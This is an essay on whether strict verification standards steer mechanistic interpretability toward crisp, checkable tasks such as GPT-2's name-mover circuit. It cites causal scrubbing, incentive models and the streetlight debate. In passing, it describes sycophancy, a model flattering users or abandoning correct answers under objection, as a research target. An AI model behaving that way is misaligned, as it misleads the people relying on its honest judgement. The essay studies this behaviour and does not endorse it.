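# Do Strict Verification Standards Steer Interpretability Research Toward Easily Checkable Mechanisms?

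## Checking a claim about a network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, or parameters, are often billions of numbers that come out of training on data. Developers design the training, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, the mechanisms that result. Anyone who has a copy of the network can read every parameter and every intermediate value, or activation, that it computes on a given input. The difficulty is working out what those numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reverse-engineering an engine, which means taking it apart into simpler pieces, forming a hypothesis about what each piece does, and then testing that hypothesis.

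A verification standard is the evidence that a claim about a network's internals needs to satisfy reviewers, benchmarks, laboratories or peers. Some researchers think that demanding standards push the field toward small networks and tidy tasks, because those are the ones people can check. Others think the standards are already too lax. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what the checking involves.

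A typical claim is "this attention head copies names." Attention heads are components of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position in a text, a head gives more or less weight to each earlier word and carries information forward from the words it weights heavily. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the last step of this prediction to three heads in the late layers, which they called name movers. They reported that these heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

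### From correlation to proof

Correlation is the easiest evidence to gather. Across 500 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how much weight a name mover gave to a name and how strongly its output pushed the model toward that name. They also tested the heads' parameters by feeding each head the internal representation of a name, as if the head had given that name its full weight, and checking whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95 percent of the time for the name movers, against less than 20 percent for an average head. So these heads do copy names when they attend to them, but observation alone can't show whether GPT-2 small relies on that copying to predict "Mary".

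The same gap affects probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a name has already appeared twice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that an accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. That information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

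To find out what the network uses, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, often by replacing its activation with an average, and measure what changes. Wang and colleagues took their averages from sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which preserves the signal that some name comes next but removes the information about which one. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that had not been doing this job took it over. Someone who ran only that experiment would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

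Programming errors can also make ablation results misleading. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited code that was meant to switch off a single head but acted after the layer had mixed the outputs of all twelve heads, so it deleted part of the combined output instead. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the faulty and corrected versions gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. With the code fixed, the top five mattered far more than randomly chosen heads, including on examples that Huang had not used to select them. A comparison with arithmetic, which tested whether these heads mattered for copying in particular, gave suggestive evidence at first (p = 0.078) and weaker evidence in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang ranks claims on five levels (correlation,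 decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role) and classes this result as an intervention effect.

Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. It replaces a component's activation with the one the component has on a different input, so it tests only the effect of the difference between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues used a version that patches a single route through the network. They kept the Mary sentence but replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a sentence with three random names. For the three name movers, the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the output normally depends on their direct contributions. This evidence is limited to the intervention and conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results show that changing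 a component changes the output, but not that the component is *the* mechanism or that the finding holds on new kinds of input.

Their warning covers two other common tools. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations, for example to make it more polite. When steering works, it shows that the direction has an effect. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that people can interpret each feature. According to Joshi and colleagues, an SAE gives a compact description of the activations. The claim that its features are the one correct set of concepts is much stronger.

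No single head completes the Mary sentence, so the important claim is usually about a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads and set three tests for it. Each test uses the average difference between the model's scores for the two names, which is 3.56 for the whole network.

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the gap, but a smaller circuit without the backup heads did about as well, so a faithful circuit can still leave out heads that matter. The completeness test is meant to detect such omissions. If one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, the two should deteriorate together, whichever heads one picks. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang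 and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets showed no serious mismatch, but a search for the worst subset found mismatches of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary, and here every head made a difference of at least 1 percent in some setting. Mixed results like these are normal. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

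Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues worked, proposed a stricter test in *Causal Scrubbing*, which criticised the field for judging its explanations by "ad-hoc methods" and a good deal of personal judgement. The test swaps every activation that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks that the behaviour survives. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the simple example of a component that only detects whether a number is even, whose activation on one even number should work as well as its activation on another. Similarly, if a name mover passes on only the identity of the name, its activation on the Mary sentence should be replaceable by its activation on any other sentence where the answer is "Mary". Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant are replaced with those from randomly chosen sentences. The test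 makes all these swaps together, many times over. If performance drops, something the hypothesis dismissed was contributing to the behaviour.

Few explanations of any size pass causal scrubbing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied networks trained with most of their connections set to zero to make their circuits simple, but even those circuits were "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", and the study fell back on mean ablation. Causal scrubbing can also require too much computation, because it handles each path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, either. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses two explanations that describe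 different internal steps with the same inputs and outputs, and causal scrubbing gives both a perfect score.

The strictest standard is mathematical proof. Running a network on every input in a finite set proves how accurate it is on that set, but this takes no understanding and, for most networks, an impractically long time. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which a program takes the network's parameters and an explanation and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. Better explanations give shorter proofs and tighter bounds. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) carried this out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. These are toy models, very small networks that researchers usually train on an artificial task so that they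 can study them completely. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Their main obstacle was small leftover errors with no pattern, which compound because a proof has to assume the worst about each one. A proof about the name movers would have to bound the worst effect that the other 141 heads and the rest of GPT-2 small could have.

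### Who sets the bar

No single body decides how many of these tests a claim must pass. Conference reviewers have the most formal say, and they don't require a claim to pass them all. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the name-mover study in 2023 even though the paper reported that its explanation failed the hardest completeness test. Much of the literature never reaches reviewers. Barez and colleagues use colour in their overview of methods to show which works were formally published. *Causal Scrubbing* appeared as a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum where a method's critics can be as influential as any referee.

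Benchmarks also set standards by fixing the tasks on which methods compete. MIB scores methods for finding circuits and causal variables, SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders, and AxBench scores attempts to steer a model toward a given concept. Laboratories choose for themselves which tests to run. Funders also take an interest in validation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, organised Sharkey and colleagues' review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the review treats validation as one of the field's open problems.

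The standards people recommend can be much stricter than the ones they enforce. Barez and colleagues find that papers often report hand-picked examples and leave out obvious baselines. Standards that nobody enforces can't do much to steer research toward easily checkable mechanisms.

### Crisp tasks and diffuse behaviours

Completing the Mary sentence is a crisp task, meaning that it is narrow, has a clear right answer, and has inputs that are easy to generate. Researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the names and places can be varied in a controlled way, and there are earlier circuits to compare with.

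Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to score than the name task. If someone shows the model a mediocre poem and asks for an honest opinion, no single word is the correct one to produce next. A tactful reply and a flattering one may share most of their sentences, and two careful readers may disagree about which is which. Yet nearly every test above compares a score before and after some change, so researchers need some way to score the replies. The evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend starts with a set of behavioural tests with clear success criteria. Writing these takes a minute for the name task. For sycophancy, researchers might count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. That is a proxy task, a measurable task used to judge progress toward a goal that cannot be measured directly, so they still have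 to argue that the count tracks the flattery they were worried about.

Sycophancy is a diffuse behaviour, but "diffuse" can mean either that a behaviour has no single right answer or that many components each contribute a little to producing it. The two often occur together and are easy to confuse, but a behaviour can have one property without the other. Copying "Mary" is a well-defined task, yet GPT-2 small uses three name movers for it, with eight backups. Refusal of harmful requests is harder to define, because people disagree about which requests are harmful and whether a half-answer counts as refusing. Yet Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that steering along a direction in the activations can induce refusal. This does not prove that refusal has one location inside the network, but it does suggest that a fairly simple intervention can induce a behaviour that is hard to define.

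Strict standards might work against the study of diffuse behaviours in two ways. There may be no score for the behaviour, in which case better measurement would help and the tests could stay as they are. Backup components may also hide the effect of an ablation, and a perfect score would not solve that problem.

### The streetlight

Critics who think the field has drifted toward checkable problems often invoke the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest rather than where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Early versions of the joke didn't include a drunk or keys. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the story to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924, where a man who has dropped a $2 bill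 on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square because "the light's better up here."

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into scholarly use in a 1964 book on the methods of the behavioural sciences. Kaplan's version is about a drunkard and a house key. He first aimed it at philosophers of science, who had polished formal reconstructions of scientific reasoning without asking whether these helped explain how scientists actually reason. He then extended the criticism to behavioural science itself, arguing that much effort there was wasted by following "the principle of the drunkard's search." A closely related idea is measurability bias, the tendency to favour questions or outcomes that are easy to measure over important ones that are not.

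The joke is a slightly unfair analogy, because the drunk knows that his keys are in the park, while researchers seldom know where the answer lies. *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physics blog post by 4gravitons, gives the example of dark matter, which physicists build experiments to look for even though it may be undetectable on Earth. When nobody knows where the answer is, it is sensible to start where searching is easiest, as long as researchers remember that this is why they started there.

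Whether strict verification standards steer interpretability toward easily checkable mechanisms therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the field concentrates on easy cases, which can be checked by counting the models and behaviours researchers study. The second is whether standards cause any such concentration. GPT-2 small has other attractions. Huang's main set of experiments on it ran in under four minutes on a single computer without a graphics processor, and a student with a deadline might choose it even if no reviewer ever asked for a control. The third is whether the concentration does harm. It might do very little if what researchers learn from name movers carries over to larger models and messier behaviours. It does real harm if those lessons don't carry over and people who could have made progress on something like sycophancy spent years studying name movers instead.

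## The case that strict standards narrow the field

Standards can steer researchers away from studying sycophancy without anyone rejecting a paper about it. Before they start a project, researchers know roughly what they will have to show, and they can pick a behaviour where they expect to succeed. The study of the Mary sentence is a useful case because the researchers explained how they picked their task.

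### How the name-mover study got its task

Wang and colleagues call the task of naming the recipient in such sentences "indirect object identification." Three steps are enough to solve it: list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one left. A program generates the test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

The 26 heads in the proposed circuit fall into seven classes, which together roughly carry out those three steps. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Induction heads, which look for what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, detect the same repetition using the output of previous-token heads, which record at each word what came just before it. Four S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) use this signal to turn the name movers' attention away from John. The remaining classes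 are the name movers, their backups, and the negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

The team picked the name task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and therefore easier to interpret. They expected a behaviour made of discrete steps to correspond to discrete components in the network, and a single circuit to produce most of it. When they announced the study, they called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability" and said that choosing tasks they expected to succeed at created "selection pressure for easy-to-interpret behaviors". They thought the name task was probably not representative of the behaviours one might want to understand.

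The task was easy both to interpret and to verify, although the first does not guarantee the second. Because the task is algorithmic, researchers know what the model should do on every input, and therefore what an intervention should change. The team reported that their criteria were especially hard to meet for behaviours that many components each support a little. One such behaviour was in their own circuit, where they never fully explained why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They suspected that most language model behaviour is spread across many components in this way.

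If they were right, faithfulness, completeness and minimality work best on a minority of behaviours, and people who hold themselves to those criteria have a reason to keep studying that minority. The team next asked readers for more algorithmic tasks that GPT-2 small can do.

Still, checkability can't have been their only concern, because they chose a real language model over a toy one. They knew it would be harder to study, but thought the lessons were more likely to carry over to larger models. They also defended the narrow task, comparing it to the model organisms that biologists study in detail to learn about other species.

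The narrow task did let Wang and colleagues make a prediction. If GPT-2 small identifies the recipient by finding the name that occurs only once, then repeating the recipient's name should cause errors. One team member spent about an hour on this idea and wrote passages that add a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. On these passages the model ranked the giver above the recipient 23.4 percent of the time, against 0.7 percent on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The team conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit did not cover.

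The conference reviewers' requests fit less well with the claim that strict standards narrow the field. Their main complaints were about some overstated claims and too little discussion of the paper's limitations, and the programme chairs asked the team to justify its claims or tone them down. One reviewer also questioned how the study averaged its score. These comments concerned measurement and conclusions, and they came after the team had chosen the task. Any pressure on that choice must therefore have come from standards the researchers set for themselves or expected others to set. Low computing costs and existing tools may also have influenced the choice.

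A stricter standard would have stopped the study altogether. A researcher at Redwood later ran causal scrubbing on the explanation and posted the results in reply to the announcement. The first experiment scrubbed only the attention heads. It left alone the MLP layers, the other main kind of component in a transformer, because the study had treated them as black boxes. The average gap between the two names' scores fell to 1.85, or 50 percent of its original value, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. A second experiment preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, which left 22 percent of the original gap, with a standard deviation of 64 points. Spreads this wide suggest that the scrubbed network scored the wrong name higher on a fair share of sentences.

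Those who worry about narrowing can point out that the team described its study as the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. If journals and conferences had required explanations to pass causal scrubbing, this one would have failed, and the next team would have had good reason to try something smaller. The obvious reply is that the explanation did miss about half the effect, and readers were better off knowing that.

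Strictness also helped the team during the work. In an early version, they ablated heads by replacing each head's activations with averages over the name-task sentences. Those averages still carried the information that some name occurs twice, so removing the duplicate detectors seemed to have very little effect. The team got sensible results only after changing the source of the averages.

### What a stricter test found four years later

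In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small rarely ranks the two names wrongly, and did so for only 225 of the 26,000 sentences in one test set. Average scores therefore barely measure whether a circuit reproduces those errors, and a circuit that always gave the right answer would score very well.

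The 26-head circuit comes close to being such a circuit. With everything else mean-ablated, it agreed with the full model on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model got right and 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit usually gave the correct answer where GPT-2 small did not. Circuits found by automated methods agreed with the model's errors more often in one case, at 41.7 percent, and slightly less often in others. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors if added back. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new data and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

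The 2022 circuit explains how GPT-2 small succeeds at this task much better than it explains how the model fails. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants interpretability to explain why a model misbehaves, and researchers found it by applying a stricter standard.

Yet the test requires tasks with a known right answer, a short list of single-token candidate answers, and enough mistakes to study. Zhang and colleagues left out a well-known task about comparing years because the model in the original study made no errors on it, and they dropped two others that yielded only seven and five errors. A model's flattery of a bad poem seems hard to study this way. Still, their final list included multiple-choice science questions, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the stricter test did not confine them to the 2022 material.

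Researchers also return to the name task because its answer is already available. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents that do interpretability work can reproduce published findings, so that they can be scored without human judges. It uses six earlier circuit analyses, including those of the name task, the year comparison and an acronym task, all three in GPT-2 small. This is a reasonable way to score agents automatically, but an agent gets no credit for explaining a behaviour that nobody has explained before. It also means that people develop these agents on the topics that suited human researchers in 2022.

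Benchmark designers can resist this narrowing. MIB, the benchmark for circuits and causal variables, has four tasks. Its designers included the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two sets of multiple-choice questions because researchers had studied those less.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists have a general model of the problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the test did not cover. The opponents' worry makes sense only if teaching is treated as two tasks that compete for the same hours.

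Suppose a worker divides effort between two tasks: *m*, whose results the employer can measure, and *u*, whose results nobody can measure. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α times measured performance on *m*. People generally don't mind working up to a point, so even with no bonus the worker will put in some hours and divide them however the employer asks. Suppose also that the whole job is worthless if no effort goes into *u*.

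If α rises slightly above zero, an hour spent on *m* earns the worker extra money and an hour spent on *u* does not, though the worker finds both equally burdensome. The worker therefore puts all their effort into *m*, and the finished job is worthless to the employer. The best contract is a fixed wage (α = 0), even though performance on *m* is perfectly measurable and the worker would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure punctuality but not care or courtesy, and a bonus for punctuality would draw effort away from both.

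In interpretability, *m* would be crisp work, *u* would be diffuse work, and the bonus would be publications, jobs and grants. The total collapse of *u* depends on strong assumptions, since few researchers are indifferent between topics. A more general version of the model lets the two tasks affect each other's cost. The best bonus for *m* is then proportional to

B<sub>m</sub> − B<sub>u</sub> · C<sub>mu</sub> / C<sub>uu</sub>

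where B<sub>m</sub> and B<sub>u</sub> are the values of a little more effort on each task, C<sub>mu</sub> is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C<sub>uu</sub> is how quickly *u* becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. If the tasks are substitutes, C<sub>mu</sub> is positive and the bonus should shrink. If *u* is valuable enough, it should even become a penalty. If doing one task makes the other easier, C<sub>mu</sub> is negative and the employer should reward *m* more than its own value would justify.

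The argument here depends heavily on the sign of C<sub>mu</sub>. Studying name movers for a month takes that month away from sycophancy, which makes the two substitutes. But the name-mover study also helps people who study sycophancy, because it produced a method for patching single routes through a network and showed that backup components can hide the effect of an ablation. People who defend careful work on small cases are in effect betting that these benefits outweigh the lost time.

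Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy that doesn't require relaxing any standard. An employer with two workers does best to give one the most easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weak incentives. A field could likewise keep strict tests for circuit claims and separately fund exploratory work on diffuse behaviours, without requiring proof by a deadline.

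### When a stricter bar changes the topic

The analogy with bonuses is imperfect because a strict standard makes every claim harder to establish rather than rewarding crisp work. Whether this changes what people study depends on how much harder each kind of claim becomes, as a small example with invented numbers can show.

| Standard | Project | Months of work | Chance of passing | Average months per accepted result |
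|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Crisp | 4 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Loose | Diffuse | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Strict | Crisp | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Strict | Diffuse | 18 | 0.2 | 90 |

Under the loose standard, a month of crisp work yields 0.15 accepted results on average (0.6 divided by 4) and a month of diffuse work yields 0.083, a ratio of 1.8. Under the strict standard, the yields are 0.083 and 0.011, a ratio of 7.5. A stricter standard shifts researchers between topics only if it increases the time per accepted result proportionally more for one kind of work than for the other. If the strict standard had only doubled the time that both kinds of project take, the ratio would have stayed at 1.8, and researchers would have published less but had no new reason to switch topics.

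The strict standard also doesn't change everyone's choice. Someone who values a result on sycophancy five times as much as one on name movers will study sycophancy under the loose standard, because five is more than 1.8, but not under the strict one, because five is less than 7.5. Someone who values it ten times as much will study it under either standard. The people who switch are those whose ratio falls between 1.8 and 7.5, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Students and others on short contracts are probably overrepresented among them, since they need accepted results soon.

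But the table counts accepted results, and some of those are wrong. Suppose that only one in ten diffuse results that pass the loose standard is correct, compared with nine in ten under the strict standard. A correct diffuse result then takes 120 months on average under the loose standard and 100 under the strict one. With numbers like these, the strict standard would drive researchers away from diffuse behaviours but still produce more correct results per month spent studying them. The critics' argument therefore requires that a decent share of the results accepted under the loose standard be correct.

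*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real verification requirements by calculating how many interventions it takes to certify a claim about a mechanism. Certifying a claim means asserting it by a procedure that has at most a fixed chance α of asserting it falsely. (This α is unrelated to the bonus rate.) The number of interventions depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If each trial provides D units of information toward that distinction, certification takes at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. With a 5 percent error rate and D = 0.01, that is about 300 interventions. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

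He and colleagues then predicted how much work it would take to certify claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and ran the experiments. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, for example that exactly two attention heads are enough for one model to recall certain facts. They also certified a claim about a mechanism for refusing requests. About nine in ten certificates took as much work as predicted, within a stated range. This is the best available evidence against the view that strict standards must keep researchers away from safety. Developers care about refusal, and a formal guarantee was practical in models some sixty times the size of GPT-2 small.

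Their mathematics also partly supports the critics. Some measures select the best candidate and then report another property of it, such as the size of the smallest group of heads that clears a threshold. When two candidates have close scores, the information per trial shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed for a certificate. A behaviour that many components each support a little probably has many groups of heads with nearly equal scores. If so, identifying its exact circuit would take a very large number of trials, while a more modest claim about the same behaviour might still need few. A standard that always requires the exact circuit would then raise the relative effort of verification, following the same pattern as in the invented numbers.

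Interventions may also take less effort than the rest of the work. People spend months finding a claim worth certifying and a way to score it, and for sycophancy those months may make up most of the effort. This argument also applies only where someone enforces the standard. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field lacks a shared set of criteria for success.

### Qualitative evidence in a young science

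Some researchers object to the kind of rigour being demanded, and would object even if meeting it took no extra effort. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that most scientists train in mature fields and bring habits that don't suit a new one. Researchers in mature fields know what to measure, while those in interpretability still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for.

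New sciences often begin with qualitative observations. People saw cells under a microscope long before anyone counted white blood cells, and lines in the spectra of elements long before Niels Bohr could calculate where they should be. Testing hypotheses against each other works well when the truth is probably among them. A physicist in the 1800s who carefully tested the available theories of why the Sun shines would have missed the answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics.

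Olah and Jermyn think that demanding numbers does active harm at this stage. They describe papers that define a metric, assert that it tracks some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully, with error bars. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's essay on research that has the form of science but lacks the substance. Measuring the metric more carefully does not show whether it tracks the property. They give an example from their own work, in which they changed how they trained models to break activations into features. The summary numbers looked promising, but when they inspected the features, they saw that the numbers were misleading.

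They also say that people publish such numbers anyway because a standard plot is defensible. The wider scientific community will at least accept that its author is doing science. This is a second way strict standards could narrow the field. If reviewers expect a score, researchers will prefer to study behaviours that already have one, as clearly defined tasks do.

If researchers can't use numbers to decide what is real, they need another test. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it could be neither noise nor a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test, and would pass even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. Olah and Jermyn think the weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, pass too. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with this kind of research.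 They mention maps that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relies on, which can look richly structured even though much of the structure comes from the image.

A more recent example shows how that can happen on the name task itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences and required it to produce the right name outright, which is harder than ranking two names. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. One feature from a sparse autoencoder, labeled "cryptographic keys", was on average about 56 times more active on the failures. An obvious explanation is that the word "keys" activates the model's concept of encryption, which disrupts its handling of names.

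The two researchers then tested this explanation. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the keys sentences from 6.7 to 4.4 percent instead of raising it. When they generated new sentences from five random seeds, the problem with keys appeared with every seed, but this feature ranked first with only one. The raw activations also predicted failure just as well as the hundred best features.

Olah and Jermyn could accept all of this. The signal of structure is supposed to show that something is there, and here it did, because the word "keys" does cause GPT-2 small to make errors. But the appealing explanation was wrong, and a reader who relied on the label would have believed it. Qualitative evidence seems good for discovering phenomena but poor for establishing mechanisms. That is a reason for researchers to publish striking observations freely, as long as they call them observations.

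The controls also took little compute. The whole study ran on a laptop, and the main run took about ten minutes. The two researchers could work this quickly because the task has a score, which let them remove the feature and recompute the accuracy. A feature labelled "flattery" would have been much harder to test.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of these requires a behaviour to have one right answer. If sycophancy is explained by a mechanism that responds to signs of the user's emotional investment, the model should flatter the user more about a poem when they mention having spent ten years on it. Careful readers could compare the replies without knowing which version of the prompt the model saw. This would be a demanding test of a diffuse behaviour, and it wouldn't require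 identifying a circuit.

### Streetlighting in alignment research

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has made the broadest version of the complaint, applying it to all of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argued that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and that selection alone could produce this result even if everyone meant well.

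The argument uses two imaginary newcomers to the field. Alice works on how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. He has some toy results to show, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his motivation and funding, even though nobody can easily measure whether his results matter. If this happens to enough people, the field ends up with mostly researchers like Bob. Wentworth adds a psychological version, in which a researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, turns to something easier, and justifies the choice afterward.

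Wentworth acknowledges that, under this model, the easy problems might also be the right ones. The model explains why researchers concentrate on easy problems but does not show that doing so is a mistake. In the post, Wentworth assumes that the field has gone wrong and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

Bob gets ahead because his output is visible, and nothing in the story requires anyone to have checked it. A field that rewarded output but had no standards of evidence would reward him just as well. Stricter standards might even count against him if they covered whether a toy result bears on the real problem. So the story supports the claim that pressure for quick results narrows research, but it gives much less support to the claim that strict verification does.

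The best objection came from Leo Gao, in the discussion under Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*. Gao agreed that much alignment work is streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy, but thought Wentworth was comparing the field with an impossible ideal. Gao recalled that critics had dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern matching that made no progress toward real intelligence, and that many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out. The work they dismissed turned out to be progress. Gao thought interpretability might be in a similar position, but that nobody could tell yet.

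Wentworth largely conceded this point. He replied that interpretability is much closer to how he imagines a field without the streetlight problem. He still thought that 90 percent of it was worthless, "usually in streetlight-y ways", but the selection pressures didn't seem too bad to him. He thought interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as he expected.

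Others objected that staying with a hard problem has drawbacks too. One commenter guessed that stubbornness had done alignment research about as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to the many research agendas from 2018 that had since made little progress. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who refuses to be distracted may be sticking with the wrong problem. A later reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensibly prioritising problems that people can make progress on.

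The same discussion contains some first-hand evidence of the pressure. One researcher wrote that he had spent too long on a "paper grind", and thought that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to do the same. He said he would have stopped sooner if he had not depended on short grants for which he needed visible progress. Longer grants would ease that pressure without changing the standard of evidence. But another commenter noted that if good work can go years without visible results, it is hard for funders to know who should get longer grants.

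## The case that standards are too loose, not too strict

Some critics blame researchers' choice of small, tidy tasks on a lack of demanding tests, whereas people who worry about narrowing think researchers choose these tasks to pass demanding tests. These critics say reviewers accept papers that don't compare a method with simpler alternatives, test it in a realistic setting or produce anything an engineer could use, so researchers lose nothing by staying with easy tasks.

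Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made an early version of this case in 2023. He complained, among other things, that papers cherry-picked their examples. A large network has so many neurons and connections that anyone who looks through enough of them will find a few that seem to form a sensible mechanism, and papers based their arguments on such examples without correcting for the number of candidates. One popular technique generates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The published images were easy to describe, but typical ones from a deep layer were much harder to describe. When another team tested how well people could predict a neuron's responses, real images that activated the neuron helped them more than generated ones did.

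Casper also objected that the tasks had solutions so simple that a person could guess the mechanism in advance. People train neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, so the dangerous failures of advanced systems are unlikely to have mechanisms that anyone could guess. Easy tasks also let researchers come up with every hypothesis by hand, but doing this for a large network takes far too much labour. Casper accepted exploratory work on toy models but thought it should not take up most of the field's effort.

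Some of this has dated, since programs now search for circuits and AI agents do some interpretability work, but the complaint about incentives is still current. Hadas Orgad and eleven co-authors repeat it in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call work actionable if its findings change what someone decides to do for a purpose outside interpretability, such as making a model safer. By their account, a new method is enough to get a paper published even if nobody has shown that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering." Researchers therefore have little to gain from choosing a realistic task over a toy one.

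They contrast this with the rest of machine learning, where a new method has to beat older ones on an agreed benchmark and researchers moved on to harder benchmarks as the field matured. Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to make such comparisons. In one of them, AxBench, plain prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Barez and colleagues find several comparisons missing, including ones with behavioural tests, random activations and single neurons.

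*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that 21.8 percent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. I would not use this figure to estimate how much interpretability research is useless. The workshop was about actionable interpretability, so people presumably submitted work they considered practical, which would make the figure lower than in the whole field. But the reviewers were looking for this fault, and one complaint was enough for a paper to count, which would make it higher.

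### Scores that random networks can pass

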